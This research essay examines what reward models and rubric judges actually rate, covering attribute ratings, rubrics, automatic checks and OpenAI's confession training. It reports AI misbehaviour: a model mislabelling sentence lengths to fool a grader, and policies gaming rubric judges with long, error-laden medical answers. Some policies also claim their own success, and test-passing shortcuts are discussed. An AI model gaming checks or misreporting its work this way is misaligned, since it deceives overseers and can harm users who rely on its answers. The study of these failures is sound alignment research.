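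Truth poses the opposite difficulty, because it can change while the text stays the same. An answer that correctly names the world's tallest building becomes false when somebody completes a taller one, but a frozen reward model still gives it the same score, because the model receives only text. On a strict reading of the causal criterion, no frozen reward model rates truth. Facts could still influence the scores indirectly, through what people wrote before the model's training, but that causal chain is long, and Larroulet Philippi warns against accepting such chains too easily. Intelligence may slightly affect income, and income affects holidays, yet nobody would accept a survey of holidays as an intelligence test.

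A feature that changes a reward model's score may not be what the score represents, just as the position of a float determines a fuel gauge's reading but the reading represents the amount of fuel. If adding citations raises the score, the model may be rating citations, or it may be using them to detect well-supported answers. Further edits can show how the score changes when citations and support vary independently, but not whether a high score for an unsupported answer with many citations is an accurate rating of citations or a mistaken rating of support.

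## Rewards defined for a named property

One way to settle whether a score rates citations or support is to state in advance which property it measures. An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y), the score of output y to prompt x. The proposal is to replace this with a relativised reward, r(x, y; P), which scores the output with respect to a stated property P, such as factual accuracy or harmlessness. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Oslo, and thank you for asking!" might score −2 for accuracy and +1 for politeness, and neither number rates the answer as a whole.

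### What a pooled score hides

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to stay awake for two nights before an exam. An ordinary answer suggests naps and some coffee, another gives an hour-by-hour schedule of dangerously high caffeine doses, and a third refuses to help. Half the raters judge helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. The table shows the scores from two scorers, each fitted to one half's choices, and from a third fitted to everyone's.

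| Answer | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naps and coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caffeine schedule | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Refusal | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Helpfulness raters prefer the caffeine schedule to the ordinary answer in 88.1 percent of comparisons, since σ(2) = 0.881, and harmlessness raters prefer it in 11.9 percent, which averages to exactly half. The refusal also wins half its comparisons with each of the other two, so the pooled scorer gives all three answers the same score, and training a policy on it does not discourage the dangerous one. The two separate scorers preserve the information that pooling discards, which is the question each rater was answering, an instance of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

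### The case for naming the property

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary reward models for two reasons. First, preference datasets record which response won but seldom why, and many public ones don't document the criteria that annotators used. The reward model has to infer a criterion from the winners, and may learn to reward length when the raters cared about accuracy. Second, one ranking can't serve every use. A customer-service chatbot may need to be brief while a research assistant needs to give detail, so the same two responses to the same prompt should sometimes rank in opposite orders. With a single score, each new use requires new comparisons and a new reward model.

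The strongest argument for the proposal, though, is that stating P directly supplies a standard for judging whether a rating is correct. The rival views of what a reward model rates had to derive that standard from the instructions to raters, the history of training or the way developers use the score. If P is factual accuracy, a high score for "east" on the Reno question is a mistake, and anyone can show this with an atlas. Overall preference offers no comparable check, because the only way to find out whether an answer deserves to be preferred overall is to ask more people what they prefer.

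Naming P also allows a new kind of test, in which a developer changes only the property and keeps the prompt and output fixed. "East" should score low for accuracy and high for being what most people would believe. If the two scores are the same, the stated property isn't controlling the rating. An ordinary reward model has no P to vary, so researchers have to edit the output and then argue about what else the edit changed.

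None of this makes the score track P. How accurate the name is depends on how P enters the scorer, which can happen in at least four ways: through the labels the scorer learns from, as text it reads, as a program that checks the answer, or as the only criterion for a second output.

### A separate score for each attribute

The simplest design asks raters several questions in place of one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. The finished dataset covers 10,681 prompts with two responses each. The team then replaced a language model's output layer with one that produces five numbers, and trained it to minimise the squared error

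Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − aᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the human rating for attribute i. P enters through the labels, since each of the five numbers learns from its own set of ratings. Because the ratings are absolute, a 3 for correctness is meant to be the same on every prompt.

The labels are still people's judgments, so the case for the belief view applies to each of the five numbers. The team screened for quality, partly by measuring agreement between annotators, and discarded about half of all annotations. Such screening removes careless ratings but keeps any mistake that annotators share. Helpfulness and correctness ratings also have a correlation of 0.94, so few responses in this dataset differ clearly on the two attributes, and a scorer has little data from which to learn the distinction.

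Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, extended the design to 19 attributes from eight datasets. They point out that converting ratings into comparisons throws information away, since a pair rated 1 and 5 becomes the same record as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts all 19 ratings and then combines them as

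R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y).

The weights gᵢ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. They depend on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The r′ᵢ are the predicted ratings, corrected for length. Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, choosing the multiple that brought the rating's correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.

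ArmoRM depends more on overall preference than its list of attributes suggests. The team took its language model from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted the 19 attribute ratings on top. They trained the small network that weights those ratings on ten datasets of ordinary comparisons. So only the ratings were fitted to named attributes, while the underlying language model and the weights were trained on overall preference.

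### Scorers that read the criterion

A fixed set of attributes can't cover a property that nobody thought of in advance. Yu and colleagues instead train a scorer that takes the property as an input. Their function S(P, Q, X) scores response X to prompt Q under a principle P written in ordinary language, and is the closest existing match to r(x, y; P). The resulting language model, RewardAnything, takes the principle, the prompt and a group of responses, then generates written reasoning followed by scores and a ranking.

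The model learned by reinforcement learning from examples that pair a principle and a prompt with ranked responses. Accuracy against the reference ranking and scores makes up 85 percent of its training reward, and the format of its output makes up the rest. More serious misrankings lower the reward more. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, for example, swapping the first two responses lowers it more than swapping the last two. In the benchmark that accompanies the model, four leading language models produced the reference rankings by consensus, and two people checked them.

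Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand and sorted them under content, structure, tone, logic and style, with no separate heading for truth. This matters because a reader can tell from the text alone whether a response uses jargon or sounds encouraging, but not whether Reno lies west of Los Angeles. A scorer might generalise well from one style principle to another and still fail on a principle that requires knowledge of the world.

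Rubrics deal with this difficulty by being specific. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, working from a reference answer to each prompt. No one trained a reward model. A small general-purpose language model acted as judge, marking each criterion as met or not, and the reward was

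r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. P is the text of the rubric.

A judge has to know the facts to apply a general criterion such as "contains correct information", but it only has to read the response to apply "says that Reno lies west of Los Angeles". The facts now come from whoever wrote the rubric, who relied on the reference answer. If the reference answer wrongly places Reno east of Los Angeles and the rubric repeats this, a judge that applies the criterion perfectly will reward the false claim every time. The error is still easier to find, because it is in one readable sentence rather than in billions of model parameters.

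Work in 2026 has developed both the rubric and the judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a learned generator to write a rubric for each instruction and a second model to mark each item. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits a criterion only if the judge also finds adequate coverage and support, and caps the whole reward when claims elsewhere in the response lack evidence. This makes it harder for a response to earn credit for one good paragraph when the claims around it are made up.

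Some of these systems can overrule the criterion they receive. The scorer in *C2* (2026) first classifies a rubric as helpful or misleading, and judges without it if it looks misleading. Part of the scorer's training reward is for picking the response that people preferred, so overall preference takes priority over the rubric. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that models wrote for themselves barely improved their ratings. The improvement was clear only after the researchers filtered the principles, keeping those whose ratings matched the known correct verdicts. *AdaPRA* (2026), which judges an AI agent's long sequences of actions in data science, can revise its rubrics as it goes. This may well improve its judgments, but a scorer that can rewrite its criterion no longer rates a property that the developer has fixed.

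### Automatic checks

When the training data are problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests, a program can judge the outputs. The reward, match(y\*, y), is 1 if the output y agrees with the known answer y\* or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of a rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1. P is written as code, so there are no raters to mislead and no learned scorer to generalise badly. This makes the design the best answer to the belief view where it applies.

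The program rates whether an output agrees with a stored answer, under some rule for what counts as agreement. If the stored answer is "west" and the rule requires an exact match, "Reno is farther west" scores 0 although it is true. A function that passes every test scores 1 even if it fails on untested inputs. The program also checks only the result. As *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes, a correct final answer earns full reward whatever the quality of the reasoning behind it, and some developers therefore add a rubric for the reasoning.

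Most requests have no stored answer, and many developers mix the methods. *RubricHub* (2026) divides each rubric into criteria that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and criteria that need a language model, such as tone or depth of reasoning. *MetaRubric* uses a method between these two, turning the facts in a reference answer into multiple-choice questions that a small reader model must answer using only the response. The policy earns reward if the reader model can recover the facts from the response. *Autorubric* (2026) contrasts rubric scores with program checks, describing the scores as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", meaning that anyone can read the criterion but deciding whether a response meets it still takes judgment.

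### A reward for honesty alone

The fourth design keeps the ordinary reward and adds a second output with its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers a user, a message asks it for a "confession". The model must list the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

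In one example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that don't have those lengths, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it did not meet the requirement.

The procedure uses one reward, r(x, y), for the answer and another, r(x, y, z; honesty), for the confession z. A separate reward model computes the second, and neither reward affects the other. A model that cheats on the task and then reports it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the confession reward. P is therefore both the criterion for the score and a restriction on which output the score can influence. The training needs no labels showing whether the answer followed its instructions, because the judge assesses the evidence presented in the confession.

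A policy that can fool the judge of its answers could presumably fool the judge of its confessions too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that doing so seldom brings more reward than confessing honestly. For example, if a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, it gets more reward on average by tricking them. If a false denial would then get past the confession judge half the time, an honest report gets more reward as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time. That should be easy, because a model that has rigged a test can show exactly how it did so.

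The argument is good for deliberate cheating, where the evidence is available. It is weaker for mistakes that the model hasn't registered, and Barak and colleagues concede that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets while leaving out problems that no one thought to ask about. "Honesty" can also mean either that a report matches the model's internal states or that it is accurate. Suppose those states represent a sentence as having 12 words when it has 13. A report of success then matches the states but not the sentence. The report is honest in the everyday sense, but OpenAI's reward model scores accuracy, so by that standard a high score would be a mistake.

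### Preferences built from several values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical reason for splitting the score. They object to the common assumption that human preferences are the basic thing an AI system should satisfy. A preference only orders two options, without showing why someone ordered them that way. Without those reasons, nobody can tell how the person would judge a new case.

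Tan and colleagues propose that people construct preferences in three stages. They evaluate the options by each value that matters to them, such as honesty or health, then weigh those values against each other (commensuration). Finally they make a decision, which is all that a comparison in a dataset records.

The middle stage can fail when someone can't compare the options. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may be unable to call either option better, without thinking them equally good. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. If raters choose at random between two answers they find incomparable, the model gives the answers equal scores, as it would if the raters thought them equally good. Separate scores for each property at least show which answer is better on each one.

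Tan and colleagues say that when a rater judges how well a response follows instructions, she is usually judging whether it is good of its kind, rather than reporting what she would like as a user. Her choices are therefore evidence about a standard, such as truthfulness or harmlessness. They argue that this standard is the proper target and that it should suit the system's role. For example, a tutor may need to give a hint where a reference tool would give the answer. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

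This resembles the view that the instructions to raters fix the rated property, but it concerns what developers should aim at, so it could be right even if existing scores represent only approval. It also gives relativised rewards limited support. Tan and colleagues discuss learning a separate reward model for each value, with weights that depend on the context, but regard this as an intermediate solution that amounts to solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. They are also wary of treating values as simple features. Even if P is named as helpfulness, the scorer still has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

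They object less to a single score in narrow settings. People buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and one number can represent the result well enough.

### Choosing the weights

Training usually needs one number per output, so a developer with several scores has to combine them. The usual formula, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives for rubrics in general, is a weighted sum:

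r(x, y) = w₁ r(x, y; P₁) + w₂ r(x, y; P₂) + …

Pooled comparisons also give each property a weight. If 70 percent of the raters in the caffeine example had judged harmlessness, the schedule would have won only 35 percent of its comparisons with the ordinary answer, and its pooled score would have fallen below zero. Whoever recruited and instructed the raters set that weight, perhaps without noticing. In the formula, the weight is a number that other people can read and dispute. Separating the criteria, as Coyne advises, has the same effect.

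Developers have to choose the form of the rule that combines the scores, as well as the numbers in it. With equal weights, the three answers to the student tie again at 0. With any other weights, either the caffeine schedule or the refusal comes first, never the sensible advice about naps and coffee. Ranking answers by their worst score would put the sensible advice first, since its worst score is 0 and the others' is −2. But that rule requires zero points that mean the same thing for both properties, which Bradley-Terry scores don't provide.

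Theory is of limited help. Tan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but it concerns combining people's preferences, not properties. If everyone's preferences and the system's obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, and Tan and colleagues doubt several of the assumptions.

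In practice, some developers fit the weights to existing verdicts. Wang, Dong and colleagues scored responses for training as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

because these numbers best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones in a public benchmark. This gives an exact answer to a question that instructions to raters usually leave open, namely how much helpfulness outweighs a small falsehood. One point of correctness is worth 1.23 points of helpfulness. Say a detailed travel itinerary with one wrong departure time gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, a bare but accurate timetable gets 2 and 4, and both get 4 for coherence. The itinerary wins, 6.8 to 6.3. If the mistake had cost it two points of correctness, it would have lost, 6.0 to 6.3. But the justification for these weights is that they reproduce somebody's overall preferences, which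 is what the separate scores were supposed to replace. ArmoRM's weights have the same origin, although anyone can read them off for a given prompt.

Other developers set the weights by hand. Gunjal and colleagues gave 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls, which a response satisfies by avoiding a stated error. They hold that factual correctness must outweigh matters such as style. An essential criterion does outweigh any other single criterion, but an important one and an optional one together equal it. Suppose a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller has one criterion of each kind. The essential criterion is the right dose, the important one is a warning about stomach ulcers, the optional one is plain language, and the pitfall is advising extra tablets for severe pain. A response with the wrong dose that meets the other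 three criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A response with the right dose that avoids the pitfall but omits the warning and uses jargon also scores 0.66.

A veto prevents such trades. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a response that commits a listed pitfall loses its credit for the final answer and for the other criteria. Tan and colleagues suggest giving people vetoes too, for instance by letting copyright holders block a use of their work that most users would enjoy. Using a veto means judging that no amount of one value makes up for the lack of another, and the veto works only as well as the judge detects violations.

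Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the rubric and asked for a single rating. This produced their strongest results overall, but it again hides the weight of each criterion inside the judge.

Some evidence suggests that the exact weights matter less than the criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, changed only how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement from either alternative it tried. This is expected when most responses do well or badly on most criteria together, because weights decide the order of responses only when criteria conflict. However, a policy under training can come to produce more and more responses on which the criteria conflict.

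The confession design doesn't have to weigh honesty against other properties when rewarding the model's second output, the confession, because the honesty score is never added to other scores. The main answer still gets a single reward covering correctness, style, safety and other properties, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions do not solve the problem of balancing them.

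## Whether the named property is the one that gets rated

Naming a property, such as accuracy, gives a scorer a standard but doesn't guarantee that the scorer meets it. The labels, judge or tests that the score is based on may track something that only tends to accompany accuracy.

### Raters' verdicts about truth

Asking raters which answer is true, instead of which one they prefer, doesn't change what they believe. A scorer trained on their verdicts could therefore track either truth or plausibility, even though it is labeled "truth".

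Asking raters which answer is true can change some of their verdicts. A rater who knows that Reno lies west of Los Angeles, but picked "east" because that answer was friendlier, should now pick "west". The question can't correct a false belief, and how much it helps depends on whether raters judge truth separately from friendliness.

The HelpSteer2 ratings suggest that raters often don't distinguish helpfulness from correctness. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so a straight-line prediction from helpfulness accounts for 89 percent (0.943²) of the variation in correctness. A reward model can learn the difference only from the remaining 11 percent. In the earlier HelpSteer dataset, the correlation was 0.8525, which leaves 27 percent.

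Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy mattered more to helpfulness once nearly all the responses were coherent. That is plausible, since wrong answers seldom help. But the same annotators rated both correctness and helpfulness, so a general liking for a response could have raised both ratings. The guidelines also defined correctness as being free of mistakes and covering everything the prompt required, so an entirely true answer with a small omission would get 3 out of 4. *Autorubric* warns against such criteria because nobody can tell which part a low score reflects.

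Annotators could tick a box if they were unsure, for instance because they couldn't verify key information. They also disagreed with one another. *Poolwise* (2026) compared single HelpSteer2 annotators with the others and found a reliability of 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence, where 1 is perfect. One person's coherence rating is therefore a poor predictor of anyone else's, however clear the attribute's name is.

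Language models used as raters can have the same difficulty. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a stronger chatbot can write answers that are better in several respects. But the overall verdicts often didn't follow from the five scores. The best statistical fit left 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and around 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first, though these are old models by now.

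Ratings of different properties are not always highly correlated. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) analysed ratings of 11,892 answers and found that correctness had a correlation of only 0.17 with completeness and 0.10 with safety, although the correlation between practicality and safety was 0.63. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward model that scores an AI agent's steps on five dimensions. All the correlations between dimensions were below 0.47, which the paper treats as a sign that the dimensions are independent.

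Low correlation between two scores doesn't show that each tracks its named property. If the correctness score tracked response length and the safety score tracked the number of warnings, the two might have little correlation even though both were mislabelled.

The way developers build these scorers can also tie the attributes together. In the design that *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses, the score for attribute k is

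r_k = w_k · f(x, y),

where f is a single internal summary of the prompt and output, and w_k is a list of weights for that attribute. If the training ratings for helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide, the fit has little reason to give them different weights. Anything that changes f in the direction they share, such as a warm opening sentence, would then raise both scores without changing a single fact. Developers can test for this by adding the sentence to a set of answers and checking whether the correctness scores move.

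### Applying the words of a criterion

A rubric replaces the raters' opinions with a written criterion, but someone or something has to apply it. For example, if the criterion is "says that Reno lies west of Los Angeles", it is unclear whether the answer "Reno is farther west than most people think" meets it. The developer could add a note requiring an explicit comparison with Los Angeles, but it would then be unclear whether "west of the city you mentioned" is explicit enough. A second note would raise more questions. Kripke's argument about "plus" has the same form, because any rule for applying a rule also has to be applied.

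The best reply is that people don't need a final interpretation to use a word correctly. A nurse can see that an ankle is swollen without a document that settles every possible case. Her judgments of new patients mostly agree with other nurses', and they change when the ankle changes. If that is enough for her, something similar should be enough for a scorer, and researchers can look for evidence of it.

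Consistent verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can be consistently wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that questions about the judge itself require either trusted labels or varied phrasings of the instruction. With trusted labels, a developer can count how often the judge wrongly accepts and rejects each checklist item. Varied phrasings show whether the judge's decisions depend on the wording.

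Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edit the output instead. They define two probabilities:

- Invariance is the chance that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it.
- Sensitivity is the chance that a verdict changes after an edit that should change it.

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, so a developer who measured only invariance would consider it perfect.

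The researchers asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and had human annotators decide which edits changed the right verdict. The judges almost always ignored harmless rewording (invariance 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict (sensitivity 0.319). Part of this result may come from the scale, since a score can move without crossing the cut-off between two verdicts.

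The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that strengthened it, by about 12 percentage points. If the original claim is that a method may improve performance in one river basin, widening it could mean extending it to all basins, and strengthening it could mean claiming that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The judges seem to have applied a narrower criterion than the one they were given.

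A judge's agreement with existing human labels can hide a failure to apply the named criterion. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of the responses, and these reproduced between 55 and 67 percent of the labels in five public collections.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed prompts made judges substantially more consistent. With the less detailed prompts, no judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion. Consistency was worst when judges rated how understandable a conversation was, with a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.7. The improvement is evidence against the view that every explanation merely needs another explanation, since longer instructions shouldn't help if that were true.

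But more detail doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models the same 600 question-and-answer pairs under different instructions. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy seldom changed much. This can happen when a judge stops accepting some wrong answers and starts rejecting about as many right ones. A policy trained with the stricter judge would then encounter different errors from one trained with the more lenient judge, even though both judges had about the same accuracy and the same named property.

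Some language model judges apply rubrics much as people do. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored 100 records of AI agents at work without seeing the model's scores. Across 1,080 rubric items, the human and model scores exactly matched 91.8 percent of the time. When they differed, it was most often because the model gave full credit where the psychologists gave partial credit.

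That competence may not carry over to another task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Competence can also differ between criteria. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 scorers on picking the best response from a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on helpfulness, at 70.5 percent, but it scored 51.8 percent on harmlessness, where eleven others did better. A developer therefore needs evidence for the particular criterion and kind of output. For a word such as "offensive", the trusted labels may have to come from the community, one of the sources of evidence Coyne describes.

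### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts tests the judge harder than grading ordinary answers does, because training makes wrongly accepted outputs more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of failure. The judge may credit a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge applies every criterion correctly.

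To measure the first, they trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent under the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent under the strong one.

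Many of the errors involved criteria with several parts. For example, if the criterion was "advises calling an ambulance and warns against driving", a judge might credit a response that only advised calling an ambulance. In other cases the judge credited a response for a claim it only implied, or for covering a related topic instead of the exact point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same, so a better judge makes fewer of these errors but doesn't eliminate any one kind.

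The second cause showed up even with the strong judge. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The table gives the average change in their ratings without the rubric.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
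| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or the response to avoid something. A policy could therefore score higher by writing longer answers that covered more of the listed points, even if they also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues observed longer answers with more false claims, but they did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the criteria, and they trained only once per setting.

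*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics and evaluated it in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Coverage measured how many case-specific criteria the answers met. Appropriateness measured whether an answer got the main decision right, using physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

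One prompt read only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to see a doctor.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no larger than the change of about one point from paraphrasing alone.

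The remedy was to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. The policy gives necessary emergency advice 20 percent of the time and meets each of two easier criteria 90 percent of the time, independently. If the scores for the criteria are added, meeting any one criterion 10 percentage points more often raises the average reward by 0.033. If all three must be met, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. Giving the emergency advice 10 points more often then adds 0.081, while the same improvement on one of the easier criteria adds only 0.018.

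Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42 percent recovered almost none of it, which is evidence that length was not the main cause. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit when an answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. This is an improvement, but the policy still scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained model.

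The results were better for creative and other writing, where two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 1.2 percent of pairs and the other in 90.3 percent. This disagreement is a reason for caution about any study that uses judgments of overall quality to show that a rubric has failed, since each judge also has to interpret "overall quality."

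Examining each dimension separately avoids part of this difficulty. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fell systematically while the total rose. They attribute this to rubrics that cover some dimensions heavily and omit others. Their method compares responses against each other within each dimension and recovers missing dimensions from an overall preference signal. It produced better responses in their tests, but the quality of the recovered dimensions depends on the quality of the preferences used to recover them.

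A policy may also learn to claim success. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that gained high scores partly by stating that they were correct or met the rubric. The scores fell when the researchers regraded the responses with instructions not to reward such claims alone. For one policy, after 600 training steps, all eight responses earned full credit on 41.2 percent of prompts, so the rubric scores did not distinguish between them.

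### Passing a test and being correct

An automatic check can replace the judge, but it rewards passing the check, which isn't always the same as being correct. In 2026, OpenAI audited coding benchmarks and found tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a task might ask for a list of overdue accounts without specifying an order, while its test expects alphabetical order. The test would then reject a program that lists the right accounts by date but accept one that ignores its input and prints the test's expected output.

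These audits also provide a reply to the objection. Anyone who finds that a test rejects a correct solution must be judging correctness by something other than the test, such as the task description. Correctness is therefore still the standard, and developers can fix the test to match it. Until they do, training treats the rejected program the same as one that doesn't work.

The harm from a faulty check depends on whether the policy can predict the check's mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a referee who is rewarded for each decision that an infallible video review confirms. She gets the most reward by making the call she thinks is most likely to be right, so her calls are honest even when they are wrong.

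Suppose a referee is 70 percent sure that she saw a foul. If the review errs at random 10 percent of the time, it will confirm a foul call with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, compared with 0.34 for letting play continue. Random errors weaken her incentive to be honest, but she still does better to call the foul. Predictable errors can reverse that incentive. If she knows that the review always misses fouls in one corner of the pitch, she does better to ignore any foul she sees there.

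Barak and colleagues' argument for confessions relies on a similar condition. Honest reports are easier to support with evidence than false denials, but that advantage can disappear if the judge makes errors that the model can learn to exploit.

A reward for honesty can have side effects even when the check is reliable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports experiments in which models gave verdicts on correct and buggy programs. Increasing the reward for honest verdicts relative to the reward for bluffing should make the model more likely to report bugs, but training on the buggy programs also shifted its verdicts on the correct ones. Above a certain ratio of the two rewards, the model began to call correct programs buggy.

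In measurements on the two starting models, this ceiling was about 2.2 on the project's scale for the ratio. On code, almost no ratio raised honesty from the start without also leading the model to report bugs that weren't there. The researchers trained each model only once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. Still, the result shows why a developer needs to test both buggy and correct programs. A model that called everything buggy would give the honest verdict on every buggy program but be wrong about all the others.

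### What naming the property changes

Naming a property makes clear which standard a score should meet. If the property is accuracy, raters liking the answer "east" doesn't justify a high score for it.

Other ambiguities move to a different part of the system. With attribute ratings, whether the ratings track truth or plausibility depends on what raters believe about that attribute. With a rubric, it depends on the reference answer, how the judge understands the wording, which criteria its author left out, and how the rest are added up. With an automatic check, it depends on the tests. This is often an improvement, because people can read and repair a rubric or a test.

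Naming a property doesn't help with errors that everyone involved shares. If the author of the rubric, the judge and the people who label the test cases all believe that Reno lies east of Los Angeles, comparing their judgments will confirm the wrong score, and someone has to check a map to find the error. Naming the property also doesn't determine how a scorer will treat outputs unlike those in its tests. A score that follows accuracy on familiar answers may represent accuracy or something that has so far accompanied it, and the name doesn't settle which.
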